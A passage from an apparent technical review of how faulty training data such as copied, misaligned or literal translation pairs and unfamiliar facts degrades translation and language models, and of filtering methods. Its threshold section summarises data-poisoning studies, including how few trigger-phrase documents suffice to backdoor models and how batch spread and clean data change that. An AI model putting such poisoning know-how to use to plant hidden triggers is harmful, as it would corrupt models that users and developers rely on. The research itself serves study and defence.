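CKA = ‖H̃ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H̃ᵀH̃‖)

H and H̃ hold the two layers' centred vectors for the same test inputs, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if both layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from any rotation or rescaling.

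Early layers stayed similar in most cases, while the later layers, which hold most of the task information, changed much more. Attention patterns barely changed. In a check for chance differences, clean models trained with different seeds had similarities of at least 0.89, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for the models trained on noisy data. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes how a model performs a task more than how it processes its input. But the later layers also changed for test inputs whose outputs stayed the same, so large internal changes don't always cause visible failures.

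### A fault that follows a rule

Zhu and colleagues gave every source the same kind of poor translation, instead of giving some sources an unrelated target. In one version, an older translation system translated each English sentence as a whole. In the other, it translated each word separately, and the researchers joined the results. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 on 32 or 1,024 of these pairs.

Fine-tuning only from English to German, with word-by-word translations as targets, made the model translate literally in other directions too. It translated a German sentence that means "I find that really annoying" as "The find I honestly said very annoying". Its translations from Chinese to English were also literal, with outputs such as "Avoid again happen this way". Whole-sentence machine translations did less harm as targets. The drop in quality was sometimes visible with only 32 training pairs.

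The same fault in Hausa did less damage, especially to translation from English into other languages. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's grasp of Hausa is too weak for it to detect that the targets are literal translations, so it learns only that the task is translation. In German, they suggest, it can detect the odd word order and learns it as part of the task.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares only two languages. The older translation system may also have made different mistakes with single words in each, so the model's familiarity with the languages may not be the only difference. A stronger test would apply the same distortion, such as reversed word order, to several languages that the model knows to different degrees.

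A fault in the source did much less harm, and in some cases it helped by reducing another problem that came from good data.

### Echoing the source without any copied pairs

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-2 only on translation into English and then asked it to translate out of English. Quality dropped sharply, and the model often repeated the English source instead of translating it. The training data came from the human-translated test sets of the annual WMT competitions and contained no deliberately copied pairs.

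Every target in that training set was in English, so always writing English fitted every example. The instructions named the target language, but the model could reach a low loss without using that information. When the input is already in English, the easiest way to keep its meaning and write English is to repeat it. The model mBART also tended to copy, but that tendency came from its pretraining, whereas fine-tuning caused the copying here.

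The echoing depended on the role of English. Models trained to translate from German to French, or from English to Chinese, did well in most other directions. Training models to translate into another language and testing them on translation into English caused a smaller drop. Zhu and colleagues think this is because Llama-2 learned mostly from English text and may treat English differently. Training on a mix of directions avoids the problem. With 1,024 pairs, training in both directions between English and German worked as well as training on all ten directions.

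Bad pairs and one-sided good pairs can lead to the same failure. A developer who finds copied output in a fine-tuned model should check whether the fine-tuning set contains copied pairs and which languages appear on its target side.

### Why does a model imitate one fault and ignore another?

Cross-entropy training reinforces whatever helps the model predict the next token. If every target is a word-by-word translation, the model can predict the targets much better by translating word by word. Each pair pushes the weights in a similar direction, and the word-by-word rule also works on new sentences.

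The model can't learn such a rule from unrelated targets. It can lower its loss on them by memorising each pair or by giving some probability to French sentences in general. As with the varied mismatches in Raunak and colleagues' experiment, each wrong target is too rare to become more probable than a short translation. If 8,000 of 20,000 references are unrelated and all different, a model that matches these frequencies gives each one a probability of 0.00005 on a new input.

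Copied pairs belong in the same group as word-by-word targets, because repeating the input is about the simplest rule a model could learn. This helps explain why copied pairs did much more harm than shuffled ones in most of the earlier experiments.

The share of faulty pairs may also explain part of the contrast between the two fine-tuning studies. All of the target sentences in the word-by-word experiment were faulty, but at most 40% of the references in the random experiment were. A fair comparison would mix literal translations with normal ones in the same proportions that the random experiment used for unrelated references.

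Wrong answers can also do serious harm even when their wording has no obvious pattern. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), GPT-4o's performance dropped sharply when just 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect, so a larger model is not automatically safe.

### Correct targets that the model can't work out

A misaligned target is hard to learn from because the source gives no basis for predicting it. A correct answer can have the same problem if it is an arbitrary fact the model has never read, like the stranger's birthday in Kalai and colleagues' argument.

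Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model reduces its loss on such examples by learning a "blind guess". This is the one distribution over answers that fits all the unfamiliar examples best:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target of example i, and L is the loss. P doesn't depend on the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, P_unf is simply how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

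One experiment fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half of the unfamiliar examples had the target B and half had C, while the familiar examples were still spread evenly. On new questions that were hard for the model, the first version moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second moved towards B and C. Both still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

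In a second test, on trivia questions, Kang and colleagues gave the unfamiliar training questions the target "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets without regard to familiarity, the resulting model gave the reply about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. The effect depended on whether the model could tell which questions called for the reply. A model can similarly learn to confine a fault to one recognisable kind of text.

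### New facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning on new facts also harms a model's answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that their model hallucinated more as this share increased.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They asked each model every question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model got it right every time and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known before training.

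In the main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on these other facts rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The drop was also small when the researchers updated only the attention layers, in which case the model learned almost none of the unknown facts. Both results suggest that learning the unknown facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

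To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes as names. Training on a million invented places lowered accuracy on the known facts by 39 points with the realistic names, but by no more than 4 with the codes. With 10,000 places, the drop grew as the names became more similar to real ones, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

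They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each name to a vector for its answer. A training step on a new name j with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old name h by approximately

δ = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, k_j and k_h are the vectors of the two names, u_y and u_a are the vectors of the answers, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. Training the model to say that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. A random code's vector has little in common with Milan's, so training on the code leaves the answer for Milan almost unchanged.

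Kaplan and colleagues argue that a general habit of guessing can't easily explain their result, since the model saw equally many new facts in both conditions. But the model could easily learn to guess only when it sees a code-like name, which would also leave questions about Milan unharmed. Measurements inside the network favour their explanation, because the vectors of known names moved about twice as far during training on realistic names as during training on codes.

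The two accounts can both be right, because Kang and colleagues describe what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, while Kaplan and colleagues describe how it loses answers it had. Kaplan and colleagues also limited the loss to about 2 points of accuracy by adding a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself, and the model still learned the new facts.

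### Do ordinary instruction data have the same effect?

The effect is smaller but still visible in more natural data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. Its final accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest that any of their runs reached, but only 2.6 points below the base model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

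Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the responses in another instruction dataset into individual claims. They asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each claim and repeated each question once. A claim counted as known if the model gave a matching answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to at most two. About 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge passed this test.

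They then made three training sets that were meant to differ only in the share of known claims. All three had the same prompts, the same 1,777 answers to shorten and the same 302 refusals. The table shows how the resulting models did when writing about 500 varied topics and 500 people.

| Known claims in training | Claims supported, topics | Refusals, topics | Claims supported, people | Refusals, people |
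|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

Training data with half unknown claims did about as much harm as data with only unknown claims. The responses differed in length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first set to 12.6 in the last, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of unknown claims. The model trained on known claims made fewer false statements partly because it wrote less. It wrote 2,679 supported claims about people, while the model in the middle row wrote 4,268.

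The refusals fit the blind-guess account. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first had few targets containing information it lacked, so it could learn to refuse when it lacked the answer. The other two also trained on confident answers in such cases.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) also found that unfamiliar knowledge in instruction data can make models less truthful, even as fine-tuning makes their answers more informative. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compares models on 2,500 prompts from five sciences and finds that those fine-tuned on scientific data are less reliable in all five. That comparison didn't isolate the effect of unknown facts, and its automatic fact-checkers agreed only modestly with experts.

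In translation, a model can work out most of the target from the source and its knowledge of the languages, so this problem should mainly affect rare names, technical terms and languages the model barely knows. The risk is greater with summarisation datasets such as XSum, whose reference summaries often include facts that are not in the article.

### What current language-model translators get wrong

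Language models fail in more varied ways than older translation systems. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues saw ChatGPT answer in the wrong language, add text or decline to translate. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts all of these as hallucinations, along with untranslated passages and repetition. Raunak and colleagues had earlier treated copying as separate from hallucination, so newer hallucination rates may include failures that older ones left out.

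Added text is particularly hard to catch. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes language model outputs in which only part of the text, sometimes very little, is detached from the source, and that part reads well. Older detectors flag translations that make little use of the source as a whole, so they may miss a faithful translation with one invented clause at the end. Loops are easier to find because a program can count repeated phrases.

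Languages with little data still have the worst failures. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examines translations into English from several such languages. For the African languages Dinka and Kanuri, BLEU was around 10 and hallucinations were common with every model. In conversations about medicine, often all the outputs were hallucinated. Some outputs were unrelated to the source, some only shared its topic, and others translated it and then added more. Many contained misinformation or racist, sexist or violent text. Gemini did better from Nigerian Fulfulde, with a BLEU score of 21, but the researchers still considered this too low to use.

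When translating into small languages, language models also make up words, as *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) documents for Irish. A made-up word can look right to anyone who doesn't speak the language well, and a score based on overlap penalizes it no more than any other wrong word.

Fine-tuning on more translation pairs won't necessarily solve these problems. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) finds that training only on such pairs improves general translation quality but makes language models lose other abilities useful for translation. Adding ordinary text in one language to the training data preserved more of those abilities and improved quality further.

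Many of the outputs from Dinka and Kanuri had religious themes, and a few centred on one key word from the source. Religious texts make up much of the translated material in many small languages, so a model with little other data may produce religious text, much as Müller and colleagues' model produced medical text. Misaligned pairs that share only a key word, like the English and Tamil sentences about light, could teach a model to keep that word and make up the rest. The outputs alone don't show whether scarce data or bad pairs caused them, because the languages with the least data also tend to have the worst pairs.

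## Is the threshold a share of the data or a number of examples?

Experiments have found both kinds of threshold, and which one applies seems to depend on whether the data also contains good examples with similar inputs. Copied pairs appear alongside ordinary translations of similar sentences, so their share of the data matters. When a rare phrase occurs only in the bad examples, no good examples counteract them, so their number seems to matter instead. In one large experiment, 250 documents with such a phrase were enough to change the behaviour of every model, although they made up a far smaller share of the largest model's data than of the smallest's.

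A threshold here is a point where a small increase in bad data sharply changes the output. Without one, failures grow roughly in proportion to the bad data, so doubling the copied pairs would roughly double the copied outputs. Finding a threshold requires testing several amounts of bad data, because a model that fails badly at 5% may have a threshold at 4%, at 0.1%, or none at all.

### How decoding creates a threshold

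Ott and colleagues showed that a threshold can come from the search rather than from what the model has learned. They chose ten words that each occurred 3,000 to 7,000 times in their training data and replaced every occurrence with one of two substitutes. At a rate of 30%, for example, they used the first substitute 30% of the time and the second 70%. They then trained a model on the altered data and counted the substitutes in its translations.

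Sampled translations closely matched the training rate at every setting. Beam search produced a substitute too rarely when its rate was one half or less, and too often when its rate was higher. Greedy search is the simplest case. If a model has learned the rate r exactly, the first substitute's share of the output is

r with sampling; 0 with greedy search if r < 1/2, and 1 if r > 1/2

Real curves are less steep because the model's estimate varies from sentence to sentence. Suppose the training rate is 40% and the estimates are spread evenly between 20% and 60%. Greedy search then picks the first substitute in 25% of the sentences, which is below the training rate but above zero.

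For copied pairs, the threshold can lie far below one half, because the many possible translations divide the remaining probability among them. In the symbols of the earlier worked example (a for starting a copy, c and t for each further copied or translated token), a copy of n tokens is more probable than a translation when

a > tⁿ / cⁿ⁻¹

With t = 0.75 and c = 0.99, the threshold is 6.2% for a sentence of 10 tokens, 0.38% for 20 tokens and 0.024% for 30 tokens, provided the beam is wide enough to keep the copy's first word. Because each sentence has its own threshold, copying increases steeply across a test set of mixed sentence lengths rather than in a single jump.

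### The evidence for a count

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that the number of bad examples can matter more than their share of the data. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The data contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random text follows a rare phrase. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

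They then had each model continue 300 prompts by sampling, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss per token, so it is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model at the end of training. With 100 documents, the phrase did not reliably produce gibberish at any model size.

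The bad documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If the effect depended on the share of bad data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 bad documents to be affected as much as the smallest was by 250.

The threshold therefore seems to lie between 100 and 250 documents, but the experiment tested no doses in between, so it can't show how sharp the threshold is. Model size could also have hidden an effect of dilution, because larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the larger amount of clean text. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against this, since the same 250 documents worked about equally well when only the amount of text changed, but that amount varied only fourfold.

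The model in this experiment produced random tokens, which were neither a copy of the input nor a fluent hallucination. A second experiment came closer to a translation failure. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a rare phrase. The share of bad examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but how often the model switched depended mainly on the number of bad examples it had been trained on.

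How the bad examples were spread across batches mattered as well as their number. When a single batch contained many bad examples, it took more of them in total for the model to learn the habit. The researchers suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate updates, and a dense batch uses up many examples in one update. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the habit, by an amount that depended on how the bad examples had been distributed.

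Fine-tuning gave a similar result across a wider range of clean dataset sizes. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many bad ones were needed to teach Llama-3.1 8B or GPT-3.5 Turbo a habit triggered by a phrase. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the claim to this experimental set-up and to simple, low-stakes habits like this one.

### Clean examples can make the effect stronger

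Later work supports part of the count claim. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 100 bad examples stayed about as effective when the fine-tuning data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more complex habit in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Larger models showed the habit more often when bad text made up 0.1% of the data. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so both the count and the share of bad text were fixed, and the comparison shows only an effect of model size.

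Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean examples can even strengthen the effect of bad ones. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. Afterwards, 8.1% of the model's answers to general questions from Michael were in a 19th-century style. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low.

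Another experiment used lists of numbers. The same model wrote lists for Michael while instructed to answer everything in German, and wrote lists for other users without that instruction. None of the lists contained German. A model trained only on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German. A model trained on those lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training for the same number of steps on Michael's lists alone had no effect, so the longer training doesn't explain the result.

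With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when all or none of them were Michael's, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. Increasing the share of bad data can therefore lower the rate. With 100,000 ordinary lists, the model also needed a minimum of about 500 of Michael's to learn the behavior.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the bad examples can't tell whether the habit belongs to the name or to the task, since the two always occur together. Clean examples of the same task without the name settle the question. Their regression model gives the strength of the learned habit as

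L = 1 / (1 + C/n_bad + C/(A + q · n_clean))

where n_bad and n_clean are the numbers of examples and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task resembles the bad one. A and C set how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of A = 50 and C = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

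As the clean data grows, the last term vanishes and the strength approaches 1 / (1 + C/n_bad). This limit depends on the number of bad examples but not their share, so the model predicts something like the count rule whenever matching clean data is plentiful. It doesn't predict a sharp threshold, because the strength rises smoothly with the number of bad examples. It also doesn't account for the researchers' observation that adding more clean data weakened the habit again once a batch contained less than one bad example on average.

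The effect depended on the name. When the researchers removed all names from the number-list data, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings. Copied and misaligned pairs usually don't have a marker like this, so there is little reason to expect that adding good translations would make those pairs more harmful.

### Where the share still matters

A rule based on count alone makes a prediction that researchers can test. If a model needs k exposures to some kind of text, and this text makes up a share r of the data, then the training time needed is

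T = k / r

so halving the share should double the training time. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this with made-up biographies mixed into ordinary web text. The biographies were good data, but the experiment asks the same question about dose. For a model with 70 million parameters, the formula held at shares above 40%. Below that, the time needed grew much faster than it predicts. At 20%, the model recalled almost nothing even after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

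The threshold was sharp for a model with 410 million parameters, which recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less but answered 80% of the test questions correctly at 40%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model lowers its loss most by storing whatever best helps it predict the whole mixture, and biographies meet that standard only above a certain share. Larger models have more capacity, so their threshold is lower.

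Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, also found that share had an effect, at much lower levels. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some once and others up to 256 times. The same insertions made up 0.08% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens and 0.016% of one with 500 billion. At the same number of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus in nearly all tests. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw the texts only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end, so dilution may reduce memorisation partly by leaving more time to forget between exposures.

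False statements that compete directly with true ones have a more gradual effect. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 topics. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. Typically 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. If we assume 30% did and exclude them, about 10% of the remaining answers were false when 10% of the statements were, and about 43% when half were, so the share of false answers was close to the share of false statements in the training data.

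Within a single training run, though, the model's answer often stayed stable for long periods and then quickly switched to the false one. All the runs had the same length, so a higher share of false statements also meant a larger number of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number mattered.

The general quality of a model's output also seems to decline gradually. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained a rare phrase followed by random or French text. They measured the damage on ordinary text without the phrase as the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, and found approximately

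Δ = K · εᵇ

where ε is the share of bad tokens and K and b are fitted constants. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2ᵇ, and nowhere does the curve jump. The values of K and b changed with model size and with the length of training, so even this smooth rule has no fixed numbers.

This kind of bad data closely resembles the bad data in Souly and colleagues' study. The same fault can thus show a threshold in the output after the phrase but not in the quality of all other output.

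### Can both findings be right?

The findings fit together if what matters is the share among inputs that the model treats as alike, not the share of the whole corpus. This is an interpretation, and none of these experiments tested it directly. If b bad examples and g good ones have inputs of the same kind, that share is

r = b / (b + g)

For a phrase that never occurs in clean text, g is zero and r is 100%, however large the corpus. There then only have to be enough bad examples for the model to learn the rule. The inputs in copied pairs are ordinary sentences, so g is very large. With 10,000 copies among a million pairs, r is 1%, and adding nine million good pairs would lower it to 0.1%.

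The copying experiments fit this account. At beam width 20, Ott and colleagues' small English–German model lost 3.3 BLEU points with about 2,700 copies in its data, and their English–French model copied 3.5% of its sentences with at least 390,000. If the number of copies determined the outcome, the English–French model should have copied almost everything. The domain effect in Raunak and colleagues' experiment also fits, since r was close to 1 for the probe sentences although bad pairs made up 12% of the data.

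Dilution can weaken what a model learns even when there are no competing examples. Nothing in the web text contradicted the made-up biographies or most of the texts in *Hubble*, but models still remembered them less well when they were diluted. The difference is probably how much the model has to learn. The 250 documents all teach one simple rule, while each biography contains separate facts that take up capacity. Misaligned pairs with varied targets are more like the biographies, and pairs with repeated targets are closer to the single rule.

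Researchers could test this interpretation directly by adding ordinary documents in which normal text follows the rare phrase. If the interpretation is right, the number of bad documents needed should rise with the number of good ones that contain the phrase. For translation, they could keep the number of copied pairs fixed and add clean pairs in steps.

### The doses side by side

The table lists doses from the experiments on translation, speech and language models. Percentages are shares of the whole training set unless the entry gives a number of examples. A dash means no decoding method is listed.

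| Source | Fault | Dose | Model | Decoding | Effect | Change with dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khayrallah and Koehn | Copies in the source language | 4.8%, 16.7%, 50% | Recurrent | Beam | BLEU falls from 27.2 to 17.6, 5.6, 3.2 | Sharp |
| Khayrallah and Koehn | Copies in the target language | 4.8% to 50% | Recurrent | Beam | At most 0.5 BLEU lost | Almost none |
| Khayrallah and Koehn | Shuffled pairs | 4.8% to 50% | Recurrent | Beam | 0.7 to 1.9 BLEU lost | Gradual |
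| Khayrallah and Koehn | French targets | 4.8% to 50% | Recurrent | Beam | 0.2% to 6.7% of outputs in French | Gradual |
| Ott and colleagues | Copied pairs | 1%, 10% | Convolutional | Beam, width 20 | 3.3 BLEU lost, then over half | Sharp |
| Ott and colleagues | Copied pairs | 10%, 50% | Convolutional | Greedy | Over half of BLEU kept, then breakdown | Sharp |
| Ott and colleagues | Two substitutes for a word | Around 50% | Convolutional | Beam | Majority overproduced | Sharp |
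| Ott and colleagues | Two substitutes for a word | All rates tested | Convolutional | Sampling | Output matches data | Gradual |
| Li and colleagues | Copied pairs | 9.1% to 33.3% | Transformer | – | 1.6 to 7.9 BLEU lost | Gradual |
| Lam and colleagues | Copied pairs | About 5.5% | Transformer | – | 12.4 BLEU lost | One dose |
| Meng and colleagues | Realistic mismatches (LASER) | 10% to 50% | Transformer | – | 0.3 to 1.5 BLEU lost to noise | Gradual |
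| Peng and Jin | Poor translations | 50% | Transformer | None (loss) | Loss rises by 31.5% | One dose |
| Raunak and colleagues | Mismatches, four arrangements | About 12% | Transformer | – | 7 to 21 of 21 probes fail | One dose |
| Frieske and Shi | Mismatches with repeated transcripts | 8.8% | Speech recogniser | – | Word error rate rises from 11.4% to 27.4% | One dose |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Unrelated references | 20% to 40% | Llama-2 7B | Greedy | At most 2.0 BLEU lost | Gradual |
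| Zhu and colleagues | Word-by-word targets | 100%, from 32 pairs | Llama-2 7B | – | Literal translations | One share |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Wrong answers | 10% | GPT-4o | – | Large drop in performance | Sharp |
| Becker and colleagues | Claims the model doesn't know | 50%, 100% | Qwen 3 4B | – | Supported claims fall from 84.7% to 78.7%, 79.0% | Levels off |
| Souly and colleagues | Random text after a rare phrase | 100, 250 documents | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Sampling | No reliable effect, then gibberish in all | Sharp |
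| Clarke and colleagues | Old bird names for one user | 600 examples, with 0 or 20,000 clean | Qwen3-8B | – | Old-fashioned answers rise from 8.1% to 71.9% | Rises with clean data |
| Churina and colleagues | False statements | 10%, 50%, 90% or more | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | – | 5–9%, 27–33%, over 55% false answers | Gradual |
| Halder and colleagues | Random or French text | Rising share | 0.1 to 1.3 billion parameters | None (loss) | Smooth rise in perplexity | Gradual |
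| Wei and colleagues | Inserted texts, equal counts | 0.08%, 0.016% | 8 billion parameters | – | Less memorised at the lower share | Two doses |
| Gu and colleagues | Biographies (good data) | 30%, 40% | 410 million parameters | Greedy | Recall rises from near 0 to 80% | Sharp |

Most of the sharp changes involve something simple to repeat, such as the input, the more common of two words, or a single behavior after a particular phrase. Randomly mismatched pairs mostly have gradual effects, at least on BLEU.

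The harm done by a given share of copied pairs varies widely between models. A share of about 5.5% lowered one Transformer's score by 12.4 BLEU points, while 9.1% lowered another's by only 1.6. The two models differed in language pair and in the amount of clean data, and small differences of this kind can change the threshold a lot. In the worked example, raising the probability of each translated token from 0.75 to 0.85 raises the threshold for a 20-token sentence from 0.38% to 4.7%. Beam width also affects the threshold.

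## How well can bad pairs be removed or made harmless?

Copied pairs are the easiest to remove. In one test on raw web data, filtering pairs by the language of each sentence raised a German–English model's BLEU score from 14.1 to 23.3, and the model stopped copying. Misaligned pairs that share part of their meaning are much harder to find, and common filters detect them little better than guessing would. Changes to the training method can undo part of the damage, and further tuning can make a trained language model hallucinate far less often. But filters and training methods also lose some good examples, which matters most for languages with little data.

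### Rules on language, length and overlap

*Mobilizing the Archive* (2026), which extracts sentence pairs from old documents in languages with very little data, filters them with a typical set of rules. It drops a pair if one side is more than twice as long as the other, if either side has only digits or punctuation, if both sides have two words or fewer, or if the spelling of the two sides is more than 90% alike. It also requires a language identifier to recognise the sentence in the larger language. It only requires that the other sentence not be in that language, presumably because identifiers don't cover such small languages.

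Junczys-Dowmunt (2018) tested filtering by language in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora*. He first trained a German–English model on 100 million words picked at random from the raw ParaCrawl data, and many of its outputs were untranslated or partly copied. He then kept only the pairs that a language identifier labelled as German on one side and English on the other, which removed nearly 70% of them. A model trained on 100 million words picked at random from the remaining pairs scored 9.2 BLEU points higher, and he saw no copied sentences in its output.

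### Scoring pairs with two translation models

These rules can't tell whether a German sentence and an English one mean the same thing. For this, Junczys-Dowmunt trained two translation models on a million clean pairs, one for each direction, and used them to score the web data. The average loss per word of a target y given its source x is

H(y|x) = − (1/|y|) log p(y|x)

where |y| is the number of words. With model A translating from x to y and model B from y to x, the dual conditional cross-entropy of a pair is

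D = |H_A(y|x) − H_B(x|y)| + ½ (H_A(y|x) + H_B(x|y))

and the pair's score is e^(−D), so the best possible score is 1. If the two losses are 1.2 and 1.4, D is 1.5 and the score is 0.22. An unrelated pair with losses of 6.0 and 6.4 scores only 0.001. The difference term helps with one-sided faults. A target that leaves out half of the source may be easy to predict from the source, but the full source is hard to predict from the target.

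The table shows results on the 2017 news test set. Each model trained on 100 million words of ParaCrawl data, chosen by a different method.

| How the words were chosen | BLEU |
|---|---|
| At random | 14.1 |
| Language check, then at random | 23.3 |
| Language check and dual cross-entropy | 30.2 |
| The same, with preference for news-like English | 31.0 |
| Language check and similarity of sentence embeddings | 29.6 |
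| Dual cross-entropy without the language check | 12.7 |

A model trained on the curated WMT data scored 29.0, so well-filtered web data was slightly better than the usual training set. Some of the last gain, from 30.2 to 31.0, probably comes from the training data's similarity to the news test.

Without the language check, the filter did worse than choosing pairs at random. Junczys-Dowmunt expected this, because the two models score identical sentences as excellent translations. For example, with the per-token values from the earlier copying example, a 20-token copy has an average loss of 0.24 and a real translation 0.29, so the copy scores better. A filter based on translation models therefore gives better scores to the most harmful pairs, unless another rule removes them first.

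In the filtering task at the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation, Junczys-Dowmunt's method came first in three of the four parts, each of which had 48 submissions. When participants could keep 100 million words to train a neural system, only 0.3 BLEU points separated the top five submissions. With 10 million words, the method led by 0.6 points.

Dual cross-entropy filtering works less well for low-resource languages because it needs clean data to start with. *Parallel Corpus Filtering via Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) also notes this limitation. The 2019 task asked participants to filter Nepali–English and Sinhala–English web data, with about 600,000 clean pairs for each. In *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, Chaudhary, Tang and colleagues (2019) report that a translation model trained on Nepali data filtered with dual cross-entropy scored 2.8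 BLEU, compared with 7.4 for their own method. On the Sinhala data, dual cross-entropy led to a score of 0.3 without a language check and 6.4 with one.

### Comparing sentence embeddings

Chaudhary and colleagues' own method used LASER embeddings. A fixed similarity threshold works badly because some sentences are fairly similar to everything. They instead compared a pair's similarity with that of its neighbours:

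m(x, y) = cos(x, y) / ½ (N(x) + N(y))

Here N(x) is the average similarity between x and the k most similar sentences in the other language, and N(y) is the same for y. A pair with a similarity of 0.80 whose neighbours average 0.78 scores only 1.03, while one with a similarity of 0.70 whose neighbours average 0.50 scores 1.40.

The submission won the part of the task in which participants kept one million English words, leading by 1.3 BLEU points for Nepali and 1.4 for Sinhala. Keeping five million words instead lowered the BLEU score with LASER from 7.4 to 3.2 for Nepali and from 7.5 to 5.0 for Sinhala, and even the best of these systems translated poorly.

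The kinds of pairs an embedding filter ranks highest depend on the network it uses. *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva, 2025) ranked English–Sinhala, English–Tamil and Sinhala–Tamil web pairs with three networks and trained translation models on the top 100,000 pairs from each ranking. XLM-R ranked short pairs with shared numbers, acronyms and web addresses highest, while LaBSE ranked pairs with shared numbers and dates highly. LASER3's top pairs were mostly ordinary text, and the models trained on them usually translated best.

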